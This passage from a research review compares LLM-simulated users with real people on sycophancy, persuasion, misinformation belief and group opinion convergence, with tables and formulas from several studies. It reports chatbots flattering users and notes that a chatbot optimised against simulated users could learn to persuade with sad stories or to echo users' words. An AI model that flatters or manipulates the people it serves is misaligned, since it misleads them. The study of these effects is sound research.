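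Naveed and Fain's experiments fit this pattern. About 200 people discussed policy questions with GPT-5.4-mini, and another 198 got its help with emails. Each person used one of four versions: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two told to be sycophantic. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The sycophantic versions did no better than the one with no special instructions, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark. However, each experiment had only about 50 people per version, so the researchers could have missed a small advantage.

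A faithful simulated user would therefore have to prefer support to blunt criticism and then lose patience with fawning. Language models can probably recognise flattery well enough for this. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4's scores for flattery and agreement matched human raters' scores at least as closely as two human raters matched each other. But a simulated user has to respond to flattery directed at it, which is different from scoring flattery in someone else's conversation.

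The closest evidence on whether simulated users reward sycophancy as people do comes from Kirk and colleagues. Each one-step increase in a chatbot's sycophancy score was associated with about 18% higher odds that people ranked it first, with no significant difference between people and simulated users. This is encouraging but doesn't show that the two groups respond alike. The chatbots' replies also differed in many ways besides flattery, and list position biased simulated users much more than people. After holding their own conversations, simulated users ranked the first chatbot on the list best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, while people showed only a mild preference for the last.

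No published study appears to have tested the question directly. A researcher would need to randomly assign people and their digital twins to several versions of the same answer, ranging from critical to fawning. The twins should see the versions in random order, and the versions should be equally long because both groups in the study by Kirk and colleagues favoured longer replies.

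## Whether the same arguments persuade models and people

A simulated user can change its opinion as much as the real person would, but in response to different arguments. If evidence from the pilot scheme persuades the real Dana but only a sad story persuades her digital twin, a chatbot trained to persuade the twin will learn to tell sad stories.

### Reason, emotion and credibility

Researchers often sort persuasive messages by three appeals from classical rhetoric. An appeal to reason (logos) uses facts, statistics, examples or causal explanations. An appeal to emotion (pathos) is meant to make people feel fear, sympathy or moral concern, or picture themselves in a situation. An appeal to credibility (ethos) relies on the speaker's experience or expertise, or on a respected source.

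| Appeal | What a persuader might tell Dana |
|---|---|
| Reason | "In the pilot scheme, most recipients kept their jobs." |
| Emotion | "Imagine staying with a violent partner because you can't afford the rent alone." |
| Credibility | "I ran a benefits office for twenty years, and I would vote for this." |

A single message can combine all three. Moore and colleagues labelled the messages in live conversations this way and found that different people respond to different appeals.

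### Replies that changed a poster's mind

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested whether the same arguments convince models and people. They used r/changemyview, the forum from which Pohl and colleagues took their comments. Posters there answer a reply with a delta sign (Δ) when it changes their view.

Chen and colleagues selected 2,262 posts from a public collection of these discussions, choosing posts whose authors had given a delta to a first reply without further discussion. They matched each successful reply with a randomly chosen unsuccessful reply to the same post, producing 3,016 pairs. They then showed the replies one at a time to eight models: GPT-5.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M2.5 and two sizes of Qwen2.5. They told each model that it had written the post and asked it to answer yes or no to whether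 the reply had changed its view.

Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the model and the poster agree, and $p_e$ the share expected by chance given how often each says yes, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Half of the replies in this dataset had earned a delta, so a model that says yes to a share $q$ of them has

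$$p_e = \tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12,$$

whatever $q$ is. Kappa is therefore twice the accuracy minus one:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - \frac12}{\frac12} = 2p_o - 1.$$

GPT-5.5 had the highest kappa, 0.178, which means it was right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest, 0.079, or 54%.

The models were similarly inaccurate but made different kinds of errors. The shares below are calculated from the error rates Chen and colleagues report for three of the models.

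| Model | Accepted successful replies | Accepted unsuccessful replies | Accepted all replies | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 27% | 33% | 56% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57% | 44% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 75% | 80% | 54% |

Chen and colleagues call GLM-4.7 resistant and Gemini receptive, but these labels depend on a sample in which exactly half of the replies had changed the poster's mind. If only one reply in ten had done so, GLM-4.7 would accept about 28% of replies and Gemini about 76%. Even GLM-4.7, the most resistant model, would then be persuaded nearly three times as often as the people it was simulating.

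The models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the posters, with kappas between 0.19 and 0.55. They seem to judge whether an argument is convincing by similar standards, which differ from the posters'.

### What worked on the posters and on the models

GPT-5.1, which was not among the eight models, labelled the appeals in every reply. Its labels agreed with those of two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

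Posters were persuaded by 41.7% of the replies that appealed only to emotion, while the models accepted 24.3% of them on average. Chen and colleagues conclude that models undervalue emotional appeals. However, there were only about 60 such replies (1.0% of the data). About 25 had persuaded the poster and the average model accepted about 15, so the finding depends on roughly ten replies. More than 97% of all replies contained some reasoning, so the data provide little evidence about how emotion works without it.

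Credibility combined with other appeals, by contrast, persuaded models more often than people. Replies that used all three appeals had persuaded 57.1% of posters, while models accepted 65.9% of these replies. This comparison is much more reliable because it covers roughly 900 replies. When replies combined credibility with emotion but gave no reasons, the figures were 42.9% for posters and 49.1% for models, again from a small number of replies. Credibility alone was rare and worked poorly on both.

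Chen and colleagues conclude that the models gave too much weight to credibility. Length may explain part of the difference, since longer replies were more persuasive to both posters and models, and a reply that uses all three appeals is probably longer than one that uses a single appeal.

A separate analysis examined how features of the text related to persuasion. It reported an odds ratio for each feature, with a value above 1 meaning that the feature was associated with more persuasion and a value below 1 with less.

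| Feature of the reply | Posters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to outside sources | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Words not shared with the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definite words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

The third row shows the clearest disagreement. Posters were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new vocabulary, a rough measure of new ideas, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. A chatbot trained against such models could learn to rephrase what users have already written instead of telling them something they hadn't considered.

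Chen and colleagues also report that longer posts were harder to overturn, and that this effect was over three times as strong for models as for people. But their design can't measure this effect in people, because every post appears with equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful replies, which makes the human success rate 50% whatever the post's length. The small human effect they report can only come from the statistical adjustment for other features, such as reply length.

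### Playing the poster or predicting the poster

Chen and colleagues then used a second prompt that described the model as an impartial observer and asked it to predict whether the reply had changed the poster's view. All eight models became more resistant, rejecting more of the successful replies and accepting fewer of the unsuccessful ones.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's verdicts changed the most between the two perspectives. It accepted 80% of replies when playing the poster, but predicted that only 20% had succeeded when it was an observer. Its two verdicts on the same reply differed 59% of the time, yet its accuracy only fell from 54% to 53%. GLM-4.7, which was already hard to persuade, gave the same verdict from both perspectives 90% of the time.

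Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to sycophancy. A model playing the poster tends to give way because it processes the argument as if it were addressed to it directly, which doesn't happen when it plays an observer. People usually show the opposite tendency, believing that persuasive messages affect others more than themselves.

Another possible explanation is that the model, as an observer, may predict failure most of the time because most replies on the forum earn no delta. That would be a sensible prediction, wrong here only because the researchers balanced the sample. They could test this by telling the model that half of the replies had succeeded. If it still predicted failure much more often, sycophancy in the first-person role would be the more likely cause.

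Switching models from the first-person role to the observer role reduced acceptance by about 24 to 26 points for replies that contained reasoning and by 14 to 20 points for the others. Models then weighted most textual features more like the posters did, but their preference for longer replies, already weaker than the posters', weakened further. More importantly for developers, a small change in prompt wording can make the same model appear very easy or very hard to persuade, so developers need human data to set the level of persuadability.

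### Noisy labels and missing personas

A delta is an imperfect record of persuasion. *Change My View?* (2026), which uses models to forecast deltas, argues that deltas almost certainly miss smaller changes of opinion, because the poster alone decides whether to award one and it is either given or not. In the data that Chen and colleagues used, a reply that changed the poster's mind only after more discussion may also count as unsuccessful.

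Predicting deltas is difficult in general. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), four models correctly identified the message that had earned the delta 54% to 64% of the time. The best results came from prompts that guided the models through known persuasion strategies.

Suppose one label in five were wrong at random. A model that recognised persuasion perfectly would score 80%, and GPT-5.5's 59% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 65%. This noise would also pull the human success rates towards 50%. The true rate for replies with all three appeals would be about 62% rather than the observed 57%, which would remove about half of the gap between posters and models. But random errors would not make posters prefer new vocabulary while models preferred familiar words.

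The models also had no persona and knew only what the poster had written, whereas the real posters had values and experiences that affected what they found convincing. A persona might not have helped much, since the twins that Pohl and colleagues built had detailed personas, yet their rankings of comments matched their own person's no better than chance. Nobody asked other people to judge the same 6,032 replies, so it is unclear how much better than 59% a human stand-in would do. The low kappas are therefore weak evidence that models are worse than people at predicting a stranger's reaction. The differences across many replies, such as the one in vocabulary, are better evidence that models and people respond to different things.

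### Repetition without argument

An earlier study, *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023), gives a more favourable picture. It tested 1,000 people in Britain and 1,000 simulated participants, played by text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3), for the illusory truth effect, which is people's tendency to rate a statement as truer merely because they have seen it before.

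Each participant rated 32 statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches", for truth, interest, sentiment or importance on a scale from 1 to 6. They then rated another 32, half of which they had already seen. If $r$ is a statement's average rating when new and $r'$ its average rating when repeated, Griffin and colleagues fitted

$$r' = r + \text{offset} + \text{tilt}\times(r-3.5).$$

The offset is the boost from repetition for a statement in the middle of the scale, and the tilt measures how that boost varies with the statement's initial plausibility. For truth, the offset was 0.26 for people and 0.54 for GPT-3. The tilt was negative for both, so the boost was larger for statements that seemed less plausible at first.

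Repetition did not raise ratings of interest, sentiment or importance for people or GPT-3. It also had no effect on truth ratings when participants had rated the statement's truth the first time they saw it. The effect therefore appeared and disappeared under the same conditions for GPT-3 and people, which is stronger evidence that they respond alike than a matching average would be. Repetition raised truth ratings twice as much for GPT-3 as for people, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

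One important difference in procedure was that people had to remember the earlier statements, while GPT-3's second prompt listed each one with the rating the model had given it. The simulated participants also had no personas and differed mainly in which statements they saw and in what order, so they were 1,000 runs of one generic participant. Although GPT-3 was influenced similarly to people, it did not always agree with them about facts. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, compared with 2.0 from people.

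Griffin and colleagues' other experiment was less successful. It used GPT-3 to repeat a study in which 7,286 people from 15 countries read a news article predicting economic decline. Some versions blamed politicians or immigrants. Of the twelve effects tested, three appeared in the same direction in both people and GPT-3, four appeared in neither, two appeared only in people and three only in GPT-3.

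GPT-3 reproduced a result that had surprised the original researchers, who expected blaming immigrants to make the article more persuasive but found that it made it less so. The effect was about eight times as large in GPT-3, at −0.93 points compared with −0.12. The original study appeared in 2020, so the model may have encountered its findings in training. The two human effects that GPT-3 did not reproduce both concerned whether people who felt deprived responded more strongly to blame. GPT-3's answers varied with the information about deprivation, but that information did not change how much the framing affected them.

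### The same test on newer models

GPT-3's result on repetition does not replicate reliably. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) gave Griffin and colleagues' statements to four small models playing social media users. Each model scrolled through five feeds of four posts and could comment on or share each post. One statement appeared in every feed. Afterwards, the model rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7.

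| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

The numbers are the differences in ratings between repeated and new statements. GPT-5 nano's differences in truth and importance were not statistically significant. Qwen2.5 rated repeated statements higher on every measure, which suggests that familiarity made it more positive in general. Repetition slightly raised Llama's truth ratings but lowered its other ratings.

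Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma 3 comes closest to people, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its other ratings. This is generous, since repetition did not raise people's ratings of importance or sentiment in Griffin and colleagues' experiment, while Gemma's rose by more than half a point. Gemma's truth ratings also rose much more than people's, but it saw each statement five times instead of once. People may also respond more strongly to five repetitions, but none took part in that version.

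The experiment produced 336,000 ratings, but the models gave nearly identical ratings when they repeated a trial, so the number of independent observations is much smaller. Differences between the feeds in which the statements appeared accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, as much as differences between the statements themselves. A simulated user's response to a repeated claim may therefore depend on which unrelated posts surround it.

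### Who believes and shares false claims

Simulated users may hold a belief for different reasons from the people they represent, even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, used three surveys of 1,571 people in the United States and South Korea. Participants rated how accurate false claims seemed, for example that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and whether they would share them. The researchers then gave a range of chat and reasoning models each person's demographics, attitudes, media habits and information about their social contacts, and asked the models the same questions.

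| Survey | Correlation of belief and sharing, people | Correlation, models | Variation in belief explained by profile, people | Variation explained, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.61 | 0.93 | 7% | 83% |
| Climate | 0.42 | 0.96 | 10% | 76% |
| Politics | 0.34 | 0.75 | 23% | 74% |

People often share claims they don't believe, because the claims are entertaining or express their identity, and don't share others they do believe. Simulated users nearly always shared what they believed. When Costello and his co-workers had a chatbot promote conspiracy theories, people's beliefs changed but their mock posts hardly did. Simulated users whose sharing followed their beliefs this closely would probably have changed both, making the chatbot look more dangerous than it was.

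The models' answers were also far more predictable from the personal profile than people's were. They depended heavily on attitudes such as trust in science and political leaning, and very little on social contacts, although information about those contacts helped predict people's answers. Choi and colleagues found the same emphasis in the models' written reasoning and in the training data of an open model, but this does not establish what caused it.

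The differences in the table are probably somewhat exaggerated, because Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of all their models before calculating these figures, which removed random variation that remains in one person's answers. But averaging is unlikely to explain why the models ignored social contacts.

*Persuasion at Play* (Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas, 2025) reports closer agreement between models and people, but with much less human data. It compared young and old, male and female, and urban and rural participants with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B simulating the same groups. The participants and simulated users read arguments for and against a claim, then decided whether it was true. On one set of rumours, urban participants were more accurate than rural ones, and men were more accurate than women. The simulated users showed the same differences.

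Only two people per group read the arguments, and another two served as controls, so a single careless participant could reverse a group difference. The paper is also inconsistent about age, reporting higher accuracy for the young in one passage and for the old in another. For individual claims, the correlation between human and simulated answers was 0.41 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.12 for Llama and 0.03 for Qwen. People read arguments written by a model, while the models read arguments written by people. The experiment can therefore suggest similar trends between groups, but it can't show that the same argument has the same effect on people and models.

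### A model's own opinions and its role

These experiments don't show whether an argument persuades the persona or the underlying model. Without a persona, a model answers from its own default views, and its stance on a basic income might be 0. When it plays Dana, its stance is −1 because the prompt sets it there. If an argument then moves it to 0, the argument may have overcome Dana's objections, or it may have persuaded the model itself, which then returned to its default view.

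To tell these apart, a researcher could give the same messages to a model without a persona, to the model playing Dana, and to real people like her. If the same messages most persuade the model with and without the persona, while different ones most persuade the people, then the persona has set Dana's starting stance but not her reasons. Chen and colleagues compared playing the poster with observing the poster, but didn't ask the models for their own opinions. The agreement between their models is consistent with the role having little effect on which arguments worked, but doesn't prove it.

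Models arguing without a persona can respond quite differently. In the debates run by Jiang and colleagues, people's emotions and personal stories were the most likely to shift GPT-4o's stance, whereas purely emotional replies had little effect on the models that Chen and colleagues tested. GPT-4o was assigned a side but not a persona, and it debated people who could respond to its answers. Either feature of the debates could explain the contrast, as could the small number of purely emotional replies in Chen and colleagues' forum data.

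Bouleimen and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-5's own stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion, while GPT-5 nano, playing a social media user, did not rate a claim as truer after seeing it five times. The models, roles and forms of influence all differ, so one result can't be used to predict the other. Research on whether persuasion makes models comply with improper requests also tests the model as itself, so it provides little evidence about how well the model would play a person being persuaded.

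## Agreement and pull towards the truth in simulated groups

When one model plays every member of a group, the members share that model's default views, whatever opinions their personas give them. If each member drifts back to those views, the group ends in agreement even though no member influenced another. Researchers who simulate discussions therefore try to separate truth bias from consensus bias. Truth bias is the drift of simulated users towards what the model treats as accurate, regardless of their assigned opinions. Consensus bias is the tendency of simulated users in a group to agree sooner and more fully than people do.

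### Telling the two apart

The average stance at the end of a discussion shows where the group has settled, and the standard deviation of the stances shows how much disagreement remains. Truth bias moves the average towards the accurate answer, and consensus bias shrinks the standard deviation.

On a settled factual question, a pull towards the truth and a pull towards agreement can produce the same result. Suppose eight of ten simulated users initially accept that the climate is warming and two reject it. If all ten end up accepting it, the two may have moved towards the accurate view or given in to the majority. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing the question or the starting opinions.

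| Discussion | Truth bias alone predicts | Consensus bias alone predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact, most start out right | Agreement on the accurate view | Agreement on or near the accurate view |
| Settled fact, most start out wrong | Agreement on the accurate view | Agreement on or near the wrong view |
| Matter of taste | Continued disagreement | Agreement wherever the starting opinions lead |

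Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues' control without discussion also helps, because truth bias should still appear in it, but changes that depend on the other members should not.

Another check relies on arithmetic. In the simplest mathematical account of consensus, the DeGroot model, each person's new stance is a weighted average of the group's current stances,

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t), \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1.$$

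An average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it. If ten people start between −2 and 0 and finish at +1, they can't have got there by averaging one another's stances.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, looked for such escapes. They had three copies of a model diagnose a disease from its symptoms and revise their answers over five rounds. The copies were arranged in a ring, and each saw only its neighbour's previous answer. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of the correct disease repeatedly rose above the highest that any copy had given it at the start. When they added a hidden belief for each copy to the averaging model, it explained 44% of the variation in step-by-step changes in new runs, up from 5%. For Qwen3-32B the addition made no difference on average, and for gpt-oss-20b it made the predictions much worse. The hidden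 beliefs seemed to pull about equally strongly in all three models, but in Qwen and gpt-oss they were close to the opening answers, so averaging could account for most of what happened.

An escape isn't always a sign of bias, since two doctors who independently reach the same diagnosis have good reason to be surer than either was alone. Copies of one model are hardly independent, though, so their agreement provides little new evidence.

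### Groups that drifted to the scientific view

Research on truth bias in simulated groups began with *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). GPT-3.5 played ten people, each with a name, age, occupation, political leaning and a one-line starting belief. Two people started at each of the five stances from −2 to 2. At each of 100 steps, the software picked two people at random. One wrote a tweet, the other read it and reacted, and a separate model scored the reaction as a stance.

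The 15 topics, five each from science, history and common sense, all had known answers. One topic was whether the September 11 attacks were an inside job. Each topic had a true and a false wording. For example, "Theory XYZ" was either the claim that global warming was real or the claim that governments had invented it.

| Extra instruction | False statements: average | False statements: spread | True statements: average | True statements: spread |
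|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.33 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Weak confirmation bias | −0.96 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Strong confirmation bias | −0.90 | 1.24 | −0.10 | 1.52 |

Every group started with an average of 0 and a spread of 1.49. Without extra instructions, the groups lost more than half of that spread and moved towards the accurate answer. They rejected false statements more firmly than they accepted true ones. Chuang and colleagues suspect that training teaches models to refute falsehoods more than to endorse truths. A tendency to reject any statement would also explain this. If so, the pull towards accuracy is half the difference between the final averages for true and false statements, about 0.9, and the tendency to reject is their midpoint, about −0.4.

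Further tests on global warming varied the starting opinions. When all ten simulated people strongly agreed that it was a hoax, the group's average still fell from 2 to −1.3. Averaging or following the majority would have kept it at 2. Groups that started with eight of ten people holding the wrong view also shifted towards the accurate one. But when all ten strongly denied the true statement, the average rose only from −2 to −1.2, so the pull towards the truth did not always overcome unanimous error. Simulated people who gave their opinions repeatedly without talking to anyone drifted in the same direction, which suggests that the pull came from the model and not from the discussion.

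Chuang and colleagues then tried to make the groups more stubborn by instructing the simulated people to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The weak instruction described them as "more likely" to believe such information, and the strong one told them to believe nothing else. The stronger the instruction, the more disagreement remained. This matches older mathematical simulations, in which people who discount opposing views split into camps.

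But the strong instruction comes close to telling the model not to change its mind. With true statements, the final spread of 1.52 is almost exactly the starting spread, so the simplest explanation is that the groups stayed as divided as the researchers had made them. The experiment shows that a prompt can prevent convergence, but not that the simulated people resisted for the same reasons, or to the same degree, as real people. Even with the strong instruction, the average for false statements was −0.90.

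No people took part, and an equivalent human experiment would be hard to run because a researcher can't make ten volunteers believe that the sky isn't blue. The groups may have abandoned their assigned views partly because each view came only from a line in a prompt, whereas a real person who thinks global warming is a hoax has reasons for thinking so and friends who agree. GPT-4 and Vicuna-33B showed similar trends, but all three models had gone through preference training, which Chuang and colleagues consider a possible cause of the shift.

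### Dividing a change of stance into its causes

*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) estimates how much of each change in opinion comes from the other speaker. Two copies of a model discussed one of twelve statements for five rounds. The statements ranged from settled facts, such as the shape of the earth, to matters of taste, such as whether pizza is better than sushi. Each copy first received a monologue expressing one of five stances. After every round, the researchers asked both copies how far they agreed with the statement and with its negation, without adding these questions to the copies' record of the conversation.

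Leaving aside random variation and a gradual weakening of each influence over the rounds, the model for the change in copy $i$'s stance is

$$\Delta x_i = \alpha(x_j-x_i) + \beta_{\text{topic}}(b-x_i) + \beta_{\text{agree}}(2-x_i) + \beta_{\text{anchor}}(x_{\text{open}}-x_i).$$

Each term pulls a speaker's stance towards some position, in proportion to its distance from that position. The $\alpha$ term is the other speaker's influence, which pulls towards that speaker's stance, $x_j$. Topic bias pulls towards $b$, the model's default stance on the topic. Agreement bias pulls towards 2, which is full agreement with the statement in the question. Anchoring bias affects only the copy that speaks second, and pulls it towards the other copy's opening stance, $x_{\text{open}}$. Negating the statement reverses the sign of $b$ but leaves the 2 unchanged, so asking about both versions separates topic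 bias from agreement bias. Bayesian estimation updates broad initial assumptions about each strength to fit the observed discussions, and gives a range of plausible values.

Suppose the simulated Dana stands at −1 on a basic income, her partner opened the discussion at 1, and the model's default stance is 0. With invented strengths of 0.2 for the partner, 0.3 for topic bias and 0.05 for each of the other two, her change is

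$$0.2\times 2 + 0.3\times 1 + 0.05\times 3 + 0.05\times 2 = 0.95.$$

Dana moves almost a full step, but the partner's current and opening stances account for only 0.5 of it. If the partner's stance were also −1, those two pulls would disappear and Dana would still move 0.45. Researchers who paired her only with opponents could mistake the whole change for persuasion.

In all six models Brockers and colleagues tested, topic bias explained more of the changes than any other single term. The models' estimated default views were near the scientific consensus on settled facts and closer to neutral on matters of taste. Truth bias therefore looks like one case of a broader pull towards a model's default view. Two copies with the same default will also converge on it without influencing each other, and a researcher who measured only the spread of their views would record this as consensus.

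For GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the two most capable models, the partner's estimated influence tended to exceed that of topic bias. Their stances also changed least overall, so this reflects weak biases more than strong influence. Grok's two copies stayed about as far apart as they began. Other biases varied between models. Llama 3.1 8B leaned strongly towards agreeing with any statement, and Qwen2.5 7B leaned towards disagreeing. A variant of Mixtral drifted towards agreeing both with the claim that Bach was a greater composer than Stravinsky and with the opposite claim.

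Brockers and colleagues also fine-tuned Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, producing one version for each of the five stances. The defaults moved towards the stances used in training, including strong disagreement that climate change matters. This supports the view that the pull comes from training, and fine-tuning gives researchers a way to change it.

The framework is limited because different causes can produce similar paths, as its makers acknowledge. They did not test people, whose prior opinions also pull them back after a conversation. Unlike different people, though, copies of one model share the same prior opinions.

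### Agreement without a right answer

The pull towards a default also appears on questions that people dispute. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026), 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo for 80 rounds. Each copy started out for, neutral towards or against the topic, and exchanged statements only with its neighbours in a network. On Bitcoin, the spread of opinions fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

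The DeGroot model correctly predicted whether groups would settle for, neutral or against only 32% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could still turn against it, while groups that began mostly against it tended to stay there. On veganism, groups were pulled towards being in favour. The speed of agreement did match the averaging theory, with better-connected networks agreeing sooner.

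The prompts encouraged some of this agreement. They set the weight each copy should give its own opinion, 80% for "self-confident" copies and 60% for "open-minded" ones, with the rest going to its neighbours' opinions. When Yazici and colleagues removed these numbers, the final spread roughly doubled, from 0.083 to 0.165, which is still small.

*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an invented topic, "What kind of person is Noah?", to remove the model's default view as far as possible. Five copies of a model each started with a different stance and read one another's messages for 20 rounds. The averaging model fitted most of the discussions fairly well and those of DeepSeek V3 almost perfectly. The fitted weight that copies gave their own previous stance ranged from 14% for Mistral Large to 34% for Qwen2.5.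 Equal weights in a group of five would be 20%, so most copies gave their own opinion a roughly equal share.

Agreement can therefore arise even on questions with no true answer. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the copies were prompted to combine the others' messages with their own opinions, which is nearly the same as being told to average them. People would also have little reason to defend an opinion about a stranger called Noah.

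*On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2024) describes three further biases unrelated to accuracy. Eighteen copies of Llama 3 70B or Mistral 7B, without personas, discussed in random pairs how much funding to give "Thing A" when "Thing B" competed for the money. Each copy started in favour of full, partial or no funding.

The copies often looked for a midpoint, a tendency that Cisneros-Velarde calls equity-consensus bias. When half of the Llama copies started at full funding and half at no funding, 82% ended at partial funding, which no copy had proposed. Caution bias is the tendency to keep granting nothing or refusing to name an amount. It was strong in Mistral, where 91% of copies ended up doing one or the other, though only a third had started with no funding. Safety bias is the tendency to raise ethical objections, which the copies did when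 "destructive bombs" replaced Thing A.

When opinions started evenly split, 66% of Llama copies still gave the bombs partial funding despite the objections. When the copies had to choose one of three options instead of writing freely, most groups agreed on partial funding, and none of the final opinions on the bombs favoured refusing the money. Multiple-choice questions, the usual format in simulated surveys, can therefore miss objections that would appear in the same model's free-text answers.

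Many human committees also split the difference. None of these experiments included human groups for comparison, so they cannot establish consensus bias in the strict sense of more agreement than people would reach.

### Real groups and their twins

The DEBATE benchmark provides human groups to compare with simulated ones, and gives each member of a four-person group a digital twin. Several of its creators also worked on the 2023 study of truth bias. Chuang and colleagues recruited 2,832 people and kept the 697 complete groups, a total of 2,788 people. Each group discussed one of 107 topics that Americans tend to disagree about, mostly taken from international opinion surveys. The topics included whether euthanasia can be justified and whether the position of the planets at birth can influence personality.

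Members privately rated the statement from 1 to 6 before and after the discussion, and wrote a short public post before each of their three four-minute chats. GPT-5-mini scored the stance of each post, and its scores agreed with human labels about 90% of the time. Because everyone talked in pairs, the researchers knew exactly what each person had read before writing and could give that person's digital twin the same information.

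The measure of convergence is the spread of the four stances at the end minus the spread at the start. If a group begins at 1, 2, 5 and 6 and only the first member moves, from 1 to 2, the spread falls from 2.06 to 1.79, a change of about −0.28. The table gives the average change for groups held out of the training data, in simulated discussions that used the twins' own messages.

| Members | Private ratings | Public posts |
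|---|---|---|
| People | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.34 | −0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | −0.58 | −0.33 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, fine-tuned | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.48 | −0.35 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | −0.22 | −0.12 |

Private disagreement barely shrank among people, but it shrank more than three times as much among their Llama twins. In one group, a participant who distrusted the mainstream news stayed at 1 throughout. Llama's version of this participant also began at 1, but came to argue for the merits of fact-checking and diverse newsrooms, and finished at 6.

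The evidence from public posts is weaker for Llama. The gap between Llama's convergence and people's was smaller than either standard error (0.14 for Llama and 0.17 for people). On topics held out of a separate training run, Llama's posts converged about as much as people's (−0.10 against −0.11). The other two models converged much more than people did, both in public and in private. Llama's private result held up when human annotators scored the stances in a sample of 20 groups, with a change of −0.33 for the twins and −0.11 for people.

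### Responding too strongly to a partner

Chuang and colleagues looked for a cause in single conversations. They compared the distance between each participant's stance and their first partner's with how far the participant later moved. People tended to move towards the partner. Llama's twins did so too strongly, much as the twins in Proma and colleagues' experiment followed their neighbours too closely. After fine-tuning, Llama's twins still moved towards their partners, but the strength of their response was closer to that of people.

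The researchers also fitted a simple averaging model to the human discussions. If $z_i$ is a person's stance and $z_q$ their first partner's, the next public stance is

$$z_i' = a\,z_i + (1-a)\,z_q.$$

The best-fitting $a$ was 0.857 for public posts and 0.924 for private ratings. A person who posts at 1 and has a partner at 6 would move to about 1.7 in their next post and about 1.4 in their private rating.

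These steps look modest, but the fitted model made public stances converge by −0.37, more than four times as much as people's did. One reason is that the model uses the first partner in every round, so the same two people's stances keep moving closer. Another is that it predicts only the typical response, whereas some real people ignore their partner or move away from them, which preserves disagreement in the group. A simulator that made the best guess for every individual could therefore still produce too much agreement in the group.

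Making Llama's choice of words more random did not stop its twins' public stances from converging. Their spread fell by 0.30 at the least random setting and by 0.41 at the most random. Forgetting seems to matter more. When the researchers removed the opening opinion and first post from the information given to GPT-4o-mini's twins, the spread of their private stances fell by 0.59 instead of 0.32.

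### What training on human discussions changed

Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on about 17,000 messages from the human discussions, training it to write each message from its author's personal details, opening opinion and what the author had read so far. Fine-tuning reduced the average gap between a twin's final private rating and its person's from 1.81 to 0.98 steps on the six-point scale.

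The change in spread alone can't show that the fine-tuned twins respond as people do. If twins only repeated their opening opinions, the change would be 0, and the fine-tuned Llama's −0.06 is nearly as close to 0 as to the human −0.10. The response to partners is better evidence, since twins that only repeated themselves would not move towards anyone.

The improvement carried over only partly to new topics. On the 32 topics held out of training, people's private spread changed by −0.08. Fine-tuning brought the models closer to that figure, from −0.47 to −0.12 for Llama, from −0.62 to −0.20 for Mistral, and from −0.67 to −0.30 for Qwen. These results may slightly overstate the improvement, because the researchers used examples from the test data to decide which version of each model to keep. All three models are small, and larger ones may need less correction or respond differently to it.

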